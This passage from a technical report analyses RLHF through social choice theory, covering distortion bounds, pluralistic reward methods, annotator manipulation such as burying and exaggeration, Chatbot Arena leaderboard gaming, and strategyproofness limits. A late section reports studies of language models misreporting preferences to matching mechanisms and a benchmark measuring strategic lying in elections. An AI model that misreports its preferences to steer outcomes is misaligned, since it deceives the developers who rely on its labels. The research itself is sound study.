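A reward model that fits its training data perfectly can still reverse unanimous preferences on new responses, because it may generalise badly. None of these papers measures how often a fully trained reward model reverses unanimous preferences. A developer with several labels per pair could measure this by counting reversals separately on training pairs and held-out pairs. Reversals on the training pairs would mean that the model had sacrificed a preference it was trained on, as in Ge and colleagues' construction.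 If reversals appeared only on the held-out pairs, the likelier cause would be poor generalisation, which changing the voting rule would not fix.

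## Strength of preference: what comparisons leave out

Pareto efficiency gives no guidance where annotators disagree. The strength of each side's preference may matter in those cases, but a comparison records only which response an annotator chose.

Suppose 40% of annotators value response A above response B by 4 units, and the other 60% value B above A by 2. A common standard for such conflicts is utilitarian welfare, the average utility *uᵢ(y)* of a response across all annotators *i*:

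$$W(y) = \mathbb{E}_i\,[u_i(y)]$$

By this standard A is better, since 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.4. Suppose every annotator chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model with these utilities as scores. The first group picks A 98% of the time and the second 12%, so A wins about 46% of the pooled comparisons. With two responses, every rule discussed so far favours B.

Comparisons lose information about strength of preference because the logistic curve is steep near indifference and flat where preferences are strong. A utility gap of 2 units raises an annotator's chance of choosing the preferred response from 50% to 88%. Doubling the gap adds only another 10 points, because the probability cannot exceed 100%. A group with a gap of 4 cares twice as much as a group with a gap of 2, but its choices are only slightly more lopsided.

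### Populations that comparisons cannot tell apart

A developer who knows the curve still can't correct for it. If every annotator valued B above A by about 0.14 units, A's share would also be 46%, but B would have the higher average utility. A Bradley–Terry model fits this single pair perfectly in both cases, so the developer can't use the fit to distinguish them.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. Halpern and colleagues explain that pooled comparisons don't identify which of two responses has the higher average utility unless choice probabilities rise linearly with the utility gap. In that linear case, response A's share of the choices minus one half would be proportional to the average gap. If annotators instead always chose the response they preferred, their choices would reveal nothing about the strength of their preferences. When 40% of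 them preferred A, it would get 40% of the choices however much they cared.

### Distortion

Even if a method can't always find the best response, one can ask how much average utility it might lose. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means no loss. They assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each annotator follows a personal Bradley–Terry model:

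$$P_i(y \succ z) = \sigma\big(\eta\,[u_i(y) - u_i(z)]\big)$$

The precision η is the same for everyone. (Gölz and colleagues write it as β, but this report uses β for the strength of the penalty.) An annotator who picks a perfect response over a worthless one 99% of the time has an η of about 4.6. The opening example fits this scale with η = 4 and utility gaps of 1 and 0.5.

If each group gives its less preferred response a utility of 0, A averages 0.4 and B averages 0.3, so choosing B lowers average utility by a factor of 1.33. Adding 0.5 to both of the second group's utilities changes nobody's choices but reduces that factor to 1.17. Comparisons don't reveal the zero point, and distortion measures the worst case across the possible utilities.

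Gölz and colleagues prove that if each annotator supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

once there are many responses. This is close to η/2 when η is large, and about 2.34 when η is 4.6.

Their construction hides one good response among many mediocre ones. With η = 4.6, suppose 19% of annotators value a special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 81% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The small group's strong preference and the large group's weak one cancel, and every pairwise share is 50%. A method can therefore only guess which response is special, even though its average utility is 0.19, against 0.08 for each of the others. Shrinking both the minority and the majority's small utility raises the ratio of these averages up to 2.34.

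If each annotator makes several comparisons, a method might find the special response from patterns in individual annotators' answers. The bound still applies to any method that gives at most an equal share of the probability to a response that loses to every other response by majority. RLHF and Nash learning both do this.

### Why Nash learning attains the bound

Nash learning, which trains a policy to hold its own against any other policy, has a distortion of at most *D(η)*, so no method can improve on its worst case when each annotator gives one comparison. The proof is short. For utility gaps between 0 and 1, the logistic curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope η/4. It lies above the straight line joining its two endpoints, which has slope σ(η) − ½. Averaging over annotators gives

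$$P(y \succ z) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\eta}{4}\,W(y) - \big(\sigma(\eta) - \tfrac12\big)\,W(z)$$

The same inequality holds for policies. The Nash policy gets at least half the votes against every rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. With the Nash policy as *y* and that rival as *z*, the left side is at least zero, so the rival's average utility is at most (η/4) / (σ(η) − ½) times the Nash policy's. This ratio, *D(η)*, limits the possible loss and equals the curve's slope at indifference divided by its average slope over the whole range.

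RLHF without a penalty picks the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most *D(η)* squared, and that for large η the worst case lies between about η and η²/4. The upper bound squares *D(η)* because Borda compares each response with the average sampled response instead of with the best one. At η = 4.6, RLHF's distortion is guaranteed to be at most 5.5, compared with 2.34 for Nash learning.

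These guarantees exist only because annotators make errors. In the classical theory, where voters always choose the option they prefer, Borda and every Condorcet-consistent rule have infinite distortion. People make more errors when they care less, so error rates indicate strength of preference, and the guarantees weaken as annotators become more reliable.

### What the penalty does to RLHF

The results for RLHF are much worse once the policy has to stay close to a reference policy. A new example with η = 4.6 shows why:

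| | Utility for 96% of annotators | Utility for 4% of annotators | Average utility | Share against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 4.6% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | – |

Suppose C makes up 99% of the responses sampled for comparison, and A and B half a per cent each. Almost all the evidence about A and B then comes from comparisons with C, which B wins slightly more often than A does, so B gets the higher reward. If the reference policy produces A and B equally often and C almost never, the penalty for departing from that policy keeps C rare. Training therefore mainly shifts probability from A to B, even though B has a fifth of A's average utility.

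In a similar example with η = 10, the loss is a factor of about 500. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η, and that it has no limit if developers don't draw the two responses in a pair independently. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in their analysis, so it has the same problem. Nash learning's distortion remains at most *D(η)* in all these cases, measured against the best policy that stays equally close to the reference.

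The example depends on a mismatch between the responses people compared and those the reference policy produces. If the compared responses had come from the reference policy, most comparisons would have been between A and B. A wins those with 70% of the votes, so RLHF would have chosen correctly. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be without the mismatch.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, re-examines the exponential result for RLHF with clipped rewards, which cannot exceed a set limit. It focuses on the mismatch between the model being trained and the model whose responses were compared, and its subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". The exponential result is best read as a warning to developers who train on comparisons of another model's responses, and is weaker evidence against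 RLHF on a model's own responses.

Gölz and colleagues also apply their results to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranked language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. The top-ranked model may not have the highest average utility. The sampling problem arises there too, because the site showed new and highly ranked models more often.

### What more information buys

One remedy is to ask the same annotator the same question twice. In the opening example, the two groups would repeat their first answer 86% of the time, while the nearly indifferent population with the same 46% share would do so 50% of the time. These figures assume that annotators choose afresh the second time, but people who remember their first answer may simply repeat it.

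Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that asking annotators the same question repeatedly identifies how much of their disagreement is lasting rather than random. Letting annotators abstain identifies how often a forced choice hides the lack of a preference. Single anonymous comparisons identify neither. Saravanan and colleagues tested their estimators only on synthetic data that matched the theory. Even with repeated questions, average utility can stay unknown, because it depends on the whole distribution of people's choice probabilities, and two answers per person reveal only the average and spread.

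Under stronger assumptions, comparisons can identify average utility. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) uses the linear model of the previous section and assumes that every voter's weight vector has length 1. One comparison per voter is then enough. Suppose each voter compares two responses whose feature difference points in a random direction. We record that direction if the voter prefers the first response, and its opposite otherwise. On average, the recorded vector is a fixed multiple of the voter's weights, so averaging over voters gives the same multiple of the population's average weights.

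This doesn't contradict Gölz and colleagues, because using equal lengths means assuming that all voters have the same overall strength of preference. A voter may care more about one pair than another, but can't care more than other voters about every pair.

Under the same assumptions, two comparisons per voter identify the whole distribution of voters, which matters when the goal is something other than maximising average utility. Halpern and colleagues compare a response with utility 2 for every voter to one with utility 3 for half the voters and 1 for the rest. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them, is higher for the first. One comparison per voter is not enough to determine which of two responses is better by a standard like this.

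A third approach asks annotators to choose the best of three responses. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) assumes that utilities follow a joint normal distribution, so people who like one response may also tend to like another. It proves that pairwise choices cannot reveal these correlations but best-of-three choices can. Suppose A, B and C are equally good on average, but A and B nearly always appeal to the same people. Annotators split 50–50 on every pair, as they would if all three were unrelated. When they choose among all three, they pick C about half the time instead of a third of the time.

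The method recovers utilities only relative to their average and up to a common scale. It requires that the responses' utilities have no further exact relationship, and it makes the stronger assumption that they are normally distributed. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the response with the higher average utility always wins the pairwise majority, which rules out the opening example of an intense minority.

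Halpern and colleagues also point to response times, since people may choose quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when they are nearly indifferent. Using response times requires a model of how speed depends on strength of preference, and the model must allow for other reasons to be slow, such as long responses or an unfamiliar topic.

### Can utilities be compared between people?

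All these methods face an objection that the economist Lionel Robbins pressed in the 1930s, that observing what people choose gives no scientific basis for comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. In the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator's choices reveal only the product of precision and utility gap. The second group in the opening example picks B 88% of the time, which fits a gap of 2 at the first group's precision and a gap of 4 at half that precision equally well. If its precision is half the first group's, both groups care equally, the second is just less careful, and B has the higher average utility. Even unlimited data from every annotator would not settle which interpretation is right, so the common η in Gölz and colleagues' model is an assumption about how to compare people.

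The best-known argument for adding utilities is a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955, cited in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026). If society's preferences over risky prospects satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone in it is, then society must rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't fix the weights. Doubling one person's utility scale and halving that person's weight gives the same ranking, so treating everyone equally still requires a common scale for their utilities.

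A defender of utilitarian welfare can answer that the conflict remains even if we refuse to compare the strength of different people's preferences, and that majority rule settles it by counting a mild preference the same as a strong one. Some comparisons also seem safe without an exact scale. For example, a person who needs the correct dose of a medicine has more at stake than one who dislikes the tone of the answer.

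### Average utility, the worst-off group or several rewards

Even when utilities can be compared across people, a high average can hide losses for some groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured this with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities, generated one comparison per person and checked the results against ratings they had held back. Nash learning gave higher average utility than serving the coffees at random, but lower utility for several groups.

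They also tested six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", which Claude Haiku 4.5 rated while playing sixteen personas. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-served group when choosers make no errors:

| Method | Coffee | Sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Group-based learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |

At η = 4, Nash learning had distortions of 1.27 and 1.32, well below the worst case of 2.07 for a whole population. But both the methods and the benchmark had to stay close to a uniform choice, which limits how large the distortion can get.

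The group-based method, GLHF, keeps a separate lottery for each group and gives each user a mixture of their groups' lotteries. Brodkey and colleagues prove that as the amount of data grows, every group's distortion bound approaches *D(η)*, even if the groups overlap. The bound approaches 1 for a group whose members share a favourite response that the policy is allowed to choose every time. The method requires each user's group memberships during training and use, and small groups need more data.

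Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF in 2024 to protect the worst-off group when everyone gets the same policy. It sorts annotators into groups, fits a reward model to each and trains the policy to maximize the reward of the worst-off group. In the opening example, if each group's less preferred response has a utility of 0 and the policy gives A with probability *p*, the groups' utilities are 4*p* and 2(1 − *p*). The lower of the two is highest at *p* = 1/3, where both groups get 1.33. Always giving A would raise the average utility to 1.6 but leave the second group with 0.

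This calculation doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups, so a group of 1% would have the same influence as one of 60%. Whoever defines the groups therefore has a lot of power. The result also depends on where zero utility is set. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure each person's welfare relative to a random choice between two responses, and on that scale maximising the lowest utility gives A half the time instead of a third.

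Wojtowicz and colleagues also allow intermediate goals, such as maximizing average utility while limiting how much any person or group may lose. In the opening example, if no one may fall more than half a unit below the coin toss, the policy could give A up to 75% of the time. Their method assumes that utilities are linear in known features and that the developer has estimated them separately for each person or group.

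A third answer is to use several reward functions instead of one. "Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment" (2025) proposes a small set of reward functions whose combined choices match the observed pairwise shares. The method doesn't need to sort annotators into groups first. For the five annotators in the running example, one reward function with a weight of 60% could rank A, B, C and another with a weight of 40% could rank B, C, A. Together they reproduce all three shares exactly, which no single set of Bradley–Terry scores can do.

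This preserves disagreement without comparing the strength of different people's preferences, but it also leaves that strength out. In the opening example, the reward functions that favour A would have a combined weight of 46% whether A's supporters cared twice as much as their opponents or everyone was nearly indifferent. The reward functions also needn't correspond to real groups of people, because different sets of rankings can produce the same pairwise shares.

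## Manipulability: what a dishonest participant can gain

All the guarantees so far concern the preferences that annotators report, which may differ from their true preferences. A method that gives more weight to strong preferences gives people a reason to exaggerate, and even a rule that uses only rankings can reward a false ranking. A participant manipulates a rule when they misreport their preferences and get a result they truly prefer to the one an honest report would have produced. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain this way, whatever the others report.

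Careless annotators who answer at random leave the order of the responses unchanged, as noted earlier, but strategic annotators lie only where it helps them. Those who want the same outcome also tend to lie in the same direction, so collecting more labels doesn't cancel their errors.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrast strategic annotators with the adversaries in earlier work on corrupted data, who alter some fraction of the comparisons. An adversary may want the model to fail, whereas strategic annotators have ordinary preferences about the model's behaviour and will report them honestly if doing so serves their interests. A developer can therefore try to solve the problem by changing the aggregation rule.

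### Burying a rival

In the running example, three annotators rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A. Reward learning follows the Borda count and puts B first. Suppose some of A's three supporters claim to prefer C to B and answer everything else honestly. The Borda points are then:

| Number of false reports | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
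| 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

One false report produces a tie, and two put A first, moving the fitted reward gap from 0.31 in B's favour to 0.27 in A's. The liars report their preference between A and B truthfully but lie about B and C, whose order matters little to them. This works because B's score depends partly on its wins over C. Under a rule that satisfied independence of irrelevant alternatives, no lie about C could change the order of A and B.

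The Borda count is vulnerable to burying, in which a voter ranks a rival to their favourite lower than they sincerely would. Each place the voter moves the rival down takes a point from the rival, even if the voter already ranked it below their favourite. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that reward learning inherits this well-known weakness, so annotators may have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

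In a larger population with the same preferences, A takes the lead if more than a third of its supporters (a fifth of all annotators) falsely report preferring C to B. If the three pairs are equally common in the data, about 7% of all answers must be false.

Burying can also backfire. Suppose all three of A's supporters bury B, and B's two supporters expect this. If those two honestly report B, C, A, they get A, their last choice. If they report C, B, A instead, C gets 7 points, A gets 6 and B gets 2. C wins, although all five annotators truly prefer B to C. The rule still respects every unanimous preference in the reports, but no report ranks B above C.

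### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Changing the voting rule can remove a particular opportunity to lie, but not all of them. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that a voting rule cannot be strategyproof if it meets four conditions:

1. It picks exactly one winner from the submitted rankings, without using chance.
2. At least three different options can win.
3. Voters may have any ranking of the options.
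4. No voter is a dictator, whose first choice among the options that can win always wins.

Every such rule has some profile in which a single voter gains by submitting a false ranking. The theorem doesn't establish how common such profiles are or how much the voter has to know to exploit one.

Copeland's rule, which reward learning follows when developers train on majority labels, resists manipulation in the running example. A already wins, so its supporters have no reason to lie. B's two supporters already rank A last, and the other three voters outvote them in both of A's pairwise contests.

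A different profile shows that Copeland is manipulable too, as is every other rule that meets the four conditions and always picks a Condorcet winner when there is one. Three annotators rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, so the majorities form a cycle. Suppose the rule picks A, the last choice of the annotator who ranks B, C, A. If that person reports C, B, A, then C beats both rivals by two to one and the rule has to pick C, which they prefer to A. If the rule had picked B or C, the annotator who ranks that response last could have done the same. This lie is the reverse of burying, because the annotator gives up on their favourite to secure their second choice.

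A policy trained on majority labels might instead produce the three tied responses equally often. The same lie would then make it produce C every time, which benefits this annotator if they value C more than the average of A and B.

The second condition matters because majority rule is strategyproof when there are only two responses, since a false vote can only help the response that the voter likes less. This guarantee doesn't extend to a reward model trained on many prompts, even if each prompt has just two responses, as in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The model learns from all the prompts together, so a false label on one prompt can change the scores on another.

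### Overstating a preference

Kleine Buening and colleagues study this kind of influence in the linear model described earlier, where an annotator can manipulate by labelling as if they had different feature weights. They prove that two methods designed for annotators who disagree are not strategyproof. Pessimistic Social Welfare, from a 2024 paper by Zhong and colleagues, maximises a cautious estimate of average utility. MaxMin-RLHF, described in the previous section, maximises the reward of the worst-off group.

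Their example for the first method has two annotators and two responses, *a* with features (0.5, 0.5) and *b* with features (0.75, 0). The first annotator cares only about the first feature and the second only about the second.

| | Annotator 1, true utility | Annotator 2, true utility | Annotator 1, reported utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| *b* | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

With honest labels, *a* has the higher total, 1 against 0.75. The first annotator then pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first. The reported total for *a* falls to 0.5, so the method picks *b*. The first annotator gains 0.25, and the second is left with 0.

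The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF if the second annotator cares equally about both features. According to the published proof, the method then always produces *b*. A policy that can mix responses would score higher on the method's own objective by producing *b* only 57% of the time, but even then the lie raises the first annotator's utility from 0.5 to 0.64.

A second result concerns the damage one strategic annotator can do to Pessimistic Social Welfare. In a numerical version of the proof, ten honest annotators each put a weight of 1 on the first feature, an eleventh puts a weight of 1 on the second, and none of them puts any weight on the third.

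- Response *a* has features of about (0.99, 0, 0), so its true total utility is 9.9.
- Response *b* has features of about (0, 0.1, 0.995), so its true total utility is 0.1.

Suppose the method accepts weights up to 10. The eleventh annotator labels as if they had a weight of 10 on the third feature and didn't care about the others. The reported total for *b* is now 9.95, slightly more than *a*'s 9.9. The method switches to *b*, and nearly all the utility disappears, in exchange for a gain of 0.1 to the liar. If the second feature of *b* is made smaller still, the ratio between the two true totals grows without limit. (The proof adds utilities up where the paper's definition of welfare takes an average, so it overstates the absolute loss but not the ratio.)

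Annotators who only choose between two responses can still exaggerate how much they care about a feature by always choosing according to it. This works because, in a Bradley–Terry model fit to one person's labels, more consistent choices produce a stronger estimated preference. Each honest annotator picks *a* over *b* only 73% of the time. The eleventh annotator would honestly pick *b* about 52% of the time but instead picks it every time.

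The example depends on the honest annotators having weak preferences. In the general proof, their strengths add up to exactly the maximum that one person may report. If each of the ten had a weight of 10 instead, *a*'s reported total would be 99 and the lie would fail.

It also depends on the developer estimating a separate reward for each annotator. If the developer pooled all the labels on this pair, *a* would still win with about 66% of them, because each label counts as only one vote. Methods that try to recover strength of preference are therefore more vulnerable to exaggeration than the standard method, which ignores how strong each preference is.

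### What a real annotator would need

To manipulate training deliberately, an annotator needs some knowledge of the rule and of other people's preferences, enough influence to change the result, and a stake in how the model behaves.

Manipulation does not require exact knowledge. In the running example, a supporter of A only has to guess that B is the main rival and that C is unlikely to win. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained over 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information. Borda was comparatively easy for the networks to manipulate, while instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest candidate round by round, was comparatively hard.

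The Pacific state of Kiribati uses Borda for some elections. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Benjamin Reilly documented both strategic voting and the strategic nomination of extra candidates there, and found that both work.

Paid annotators are in a worse position to manipulate the result than those voters, because they usually see one prompt at a time and don't know what others have answered or which responses are close in the overall count. With about 40 contractors, an average InstructGPT annotator supplied about 2.5% of the data, which is a large share for one person. But an annotator who alone ranks all the responses to a prompt has no reason to rank any of them dishonestly low on that prompt, since an honest ranking already puts their favourite first. A dishonest ranking could only help them through its effect on other prompts, which is hard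 to foresee.

Quality checks also make lying riskier. The lie in the running example is about the one pair everyone agrees on, so it would stand out if several people labelled that pair. A contractor whose labels often disagree with everyone else's may lose the work, and most contractors probably care more about being paid than about how the model discusses a given topic.

These protections are weaker when the feedback comes from users. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, US aid for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Students who need the grant have a large stake in the result and could gain influence by exaggerating their preferences. So could an organised group that wants the assistant to favour its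 politics. Users can also coordinate in public, and some may be able to open several accounts.

The argument about annotators still rests mostly on theory. Siththaranjan and colleagues infer the incentive to misreport preferences from known results about the Borda count. *Aggregation* warns that annotators may answer strategically if they believe certain patterns of answers will benefit them, but gives no example.

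### False votes on leaderboards

Public leaderboards provide more direct evidence. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, the Bradley–Terry leaderboard described earlier), users enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The candidates here are whole models instead of single responses, and their developers have a clear stake because a high rank can bring publicity, funding and revenue.

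Fleisig and colleagues tested how far a dishonest participant could raise a chosen model. They took a public dataset of about 100,000 votes on 55 models, added manipulated votes or extra models, and refitted the scores.

| Manipulation | Amount added | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| False votes, chosen by refitting the scores each time | Up to 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| False votes, chosen by a simple rule | Up to 10,000 votes | 15 places |
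| Prompts on which the model does well | Up to 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Copies of a different model | 10 copies | 15 places |
| Favourable prompts and copies together | Both of the above | 45 places |

Some of the false votes are on pairs that don't contain the promoted model. Like burying, they help it by weakening its rivals' results against third parties. The copies also exploit the ranking's dependence on those results, but without any voter lying. An added model that loses to the promoted model but beats its rival widens the gap between the two, as additional versions of C did for B in the earlier near-duplicate example. With favourable prompts, the votes can all be sincere because the manipulation is in what people ask.

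The largest rises were unusual. Copies of another model usually gained between one and seven places. Only nine models rose more than ten places under the combined method, though 23 did when the slower method chose the false votes. Ten thousand votes is about a tenth of the dataset, but many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 false votes. The easiest models to move were those just below a cluster of models with slightly higher scores.

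Fleisig and colleagues did not test these manipulations on a live leaderboard, for ethical reasons. Their main results on false votes assume that the voter knows which models wrote the anonymous answers. In a separate test, they identified open-weight models with precision above 80%, and proprietary models less reliably but still better than chance.

A large number of votes offers some protection, because the number of manipulated votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so if gaining two or three places still took up to 2% of the total, a manipulator would need up to 100,000 false votes. But Arena's specialised leaderboards, such as the one for code, are closer in size to the test data.

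Several groups studied false votes in 2025. As Fleisig and colleagues recount, Zhao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues looked at voters who recognise a model and vote for or against it. Min and colleagues also considered votes on pairs that don't include that model. Two people who co-wrote the paper introducing Arena also worked on the study by Huang and colleagues. Arena hides answers in which a model gives its name and tries to detect bots. Fleisig and colleagues know of no protection against copies of other models or skewed prompts.

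### Entering more models

Developers can also improve their rank by entering several versions of their own model, even if every voter is honest. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes, in the leaderboard's favour, that all votes follow a single Bradley–Terry model, so the ranking would be exactly right with unlimited votes. This assumption rules out the clone problem described earlier, which arises from disagreement between people and persists however much data there is.

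A developer who enters several copies of a model gains by chance, because each copy is rated on its own random sample of votes and the developer can point to whichever copy does best. Suppose ten developers each enter one equally good model, so each has a 10% chance of first place. If one developer enters five copies instead, there are 14 models, and that developer's chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36%.

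Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and enough votes per pair, a developer gains from adding a copy of any model that has a real but uncertain chance of coming first in a ranking that matters to the developer. The ranking can be narrow, such as one limited to open-weight models or to models below a certain price. With more votes, chance affects the ranking less, so fewer models have an uncertain chance of coming first.

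To estimate the size of the effect, they treated Arena's published scores on 1 January 2026 as each model's true quality. They then simulated new votes, adding one to five copies of each model in turn, and recorded the rank of its highest-ranked copy. Some models rose seven places or more with a single added copy. The gains were larger on leaderboards with 30 or fewer votes per pair.

Chance matters so much because the models differ little in quality. The top model beat the one in 20th place only 58% of the time. With 30 votes on a pair, the standard error of a vote share is about 9 percentage points, which is larger than the top model's 8-point margin over an even split. A model's overall score is more reliable because it combines votes from contests with many opponents, but neighbouring models' scores are also much closer together than those of the models in 1st and 20th place.

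Developers have had a similar advantage in practice. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a small group of preferred companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale, a 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes. The gain is larger than the gap between first and 20th place that Hays and colleagues found at the start of 2026.

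Some of that gain may be legitimate, because a developer who tests ten variants may find one that is really better. But tests on the live site suggest that real improvement doesn't explain all of it. Singh and colleagues entered several private variants and found that even identical models could score differently, giving one an advantage. Hays and colleagues add that Arena's published confidence intervals for the identical copies overlapped, so a careful reader would have had reason to treat them as tied.

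According to Hays and colleagues, private testing gives no advantage from lucky votes if the site discards the test votes and collects new ones after the public release. Arena's operator published a response to the criticism, and Fleisig and colleagues say the extent of the problems is debated.

These studies show that a Bradley–Terry ranking can change a good deal when some participants act strategically, and that companies with something to gain have used the opportunities a platform gave them. They don't show that annotators manipulate training data.

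### Language models as voters

AI judges that replace human annotators might misreport their preferences, and evidence from a related setting suggests that some language models can. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), language models with full information about everyone's preferences submitted rankings to mechanisms that match participants with partners. Under the Boston mechanism, which economists know to be easy to manipulate, agents that misreported got partners they liked better. Under a more complicated mechanism called EADA, few agents gained by misreporting, and many did worse. This exploratory analysis couldn't determine whether the agents that did worse had misunderstood the rules or had reasoned their way to a bad strategy.

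Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues have designed a benchmark in which a language model is one of five voters in 600 elections. The elections have three to five options and use five rules, including Borda and Copeland. The model sees its assigned preferences, the rule and everyone else's ballots. A program tries every ballot the model could submit and records which ones would improve the result for the model. In exactly half of the elections, the model can gain by misreporting its preferences. One prompt asks for an honest vote, another asks for the best possible outcome, a third stresses civic duty and a fourth casts the model as an expert in voting theory.

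The paper doesn't yet report results for any language model. It gives the success rate of a voter who picks a ballot at random, which a model would have to beat before its successes suggested skill. In elections where a voter can gain by lying, a random ballot improves that voter's result 22% of the time overall, 22% under Copeland and 13% under Borda. A Borda voter in these elections therefore has to choose a lie more carefully, although the best lie gains slightly more on average than under Copeland.

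A high score would show that a model can find a dishonest ballot that gets it a better result when it knows all the other ballots and has a preferred outcome. But an AI judge that labels one pair at a time normally doesn't see the other labels, and its developers don't usually give it an outcome to pursue.

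## Strategyproof rules: what honest reporting costs

A developer could remove every incentive to lie by picking one annotator in advance and training only on that person's labels, but then nobody else's preferences would count. The average utility a developer must give up to get honest reports depends on which policies the model can follow and whether annotators can receive or make payments.

### Honesty when labels are noisy

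Kleine Buening and colleagues define strategyproofness for a learned policy in the linear model. An honest annotator chooses between responses with Bradley–Terry probabilities based on their true feature weights, while a strategic annotator may label as if they had any other weights.

Let *Jᵢ(π)* be annotator *i*'s expected utility from policy π. *Dᵢ* stands for the annotator's honest labels, *D̃ᵢ* for labels based on false weights, and *D₋ᵢ* for everyone else's labels. A training method π̂ is ε-strategyproof if

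$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(D_i, D_{-i}))\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(\tilde D_i, D_{-i}))\big] - \varepsilon$$

for every annotator, every set of false weights and every set of labels from the others. With ε = 0, the method is exactly strategyproof. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.01 means that no lie gains more than 0.01 on average.

Engineers who train neural networks as auction rules measure the same quantity, which they call regret, the most a bidder could gain by lying. An and Du warn that these measurements can be too low because the engineer has to search for the best lie and may miss it, a problem that a proof avoids.

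Wojtowicz and colleagues give another test for exact strategyproofness. The other participants' reports fix a menu of possible outcomes for each participant, and a strategyproof method gives each participant their favourite item on that menu. Reward learning fails this test in the running example. A single supporter of A gets B by reporting honestly, but can get a tie between A and B by burying B. The tie is therefore on that person's menu, and they prefer it to B.

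### At most 1/k of the best average

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* annotators, an exactly strategyproof method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average utility in the worst case. With 40 annotators, the limit is 2.5%. More labels don't raise this limit, because the proof already assumes knowledge of everyone's preferences.

The proof treats training as an election. Each response has a feature of its own, so annotators can value the responses in any way. Each annotator values their favourite at 1, their second choice at slightly less than 1 and everything else at almost 0. A strategyproof method that always selects one response would then be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, it must have a dictator or be unable to choose more than two of the responses.

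Suppose one of 40 annotators is a dictator, whose first choice always wins. The dictator ranks A first and B second, while the other 39 rank B first and A last. The rule picks A, for a total utility of about 1, when B would have given almost 40. A rule that can only choose between two fixed responses does even worse if neither is in any annotator's top two.

Gibbard proved in 1977 that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over two sorts of simpler rule. One sort depends on a single voter's ranking, and the other can only choose between two fixed options. The published proof of the 1/*k* bound describes the first sort as dictatorships, which is too narrow. For example, a rule could draw one annotator at random and toss a coin between that person's top two responses. Nobody can gain by lying, since an honest ranking already puts their two favorite responses into the coin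 toss.

The published example does not work against that rule. In the example, each annotator has a different favourite, but all share the same second choice. The coin toss picks the shared response half the time, so the rule achieves just over half of the best average utility, however many annotators there are.

The example works once each annotator has 99 separate favourites, all worth about 1, and ranks the shared response 100th at almost the same value. A strategyproof rule that treats all responses alike cannot give a lower-ranked response a higher probability than a higher-ranked one, so the shared response gets at most 1% of the probability. Every other response is valuable to only one annotator. As the number of separate favourites grows, the average value the rule achieves, as a fraction of the best possible average, falls towards 1/*k*.

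Gibbard's 1977 theorem covers rules that use only rankings, whereas a training method may also respond to how strongly people prefer one response to another. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that nobody has explicitly described all strategyproof rules for participants who maximise expected utility, even with a finite list of options. The 1/*k* bound therefore holds for methods that always pick one response and for lotteries based on rankings, but it needs a further argument for lotteries that respond to strength of preference.

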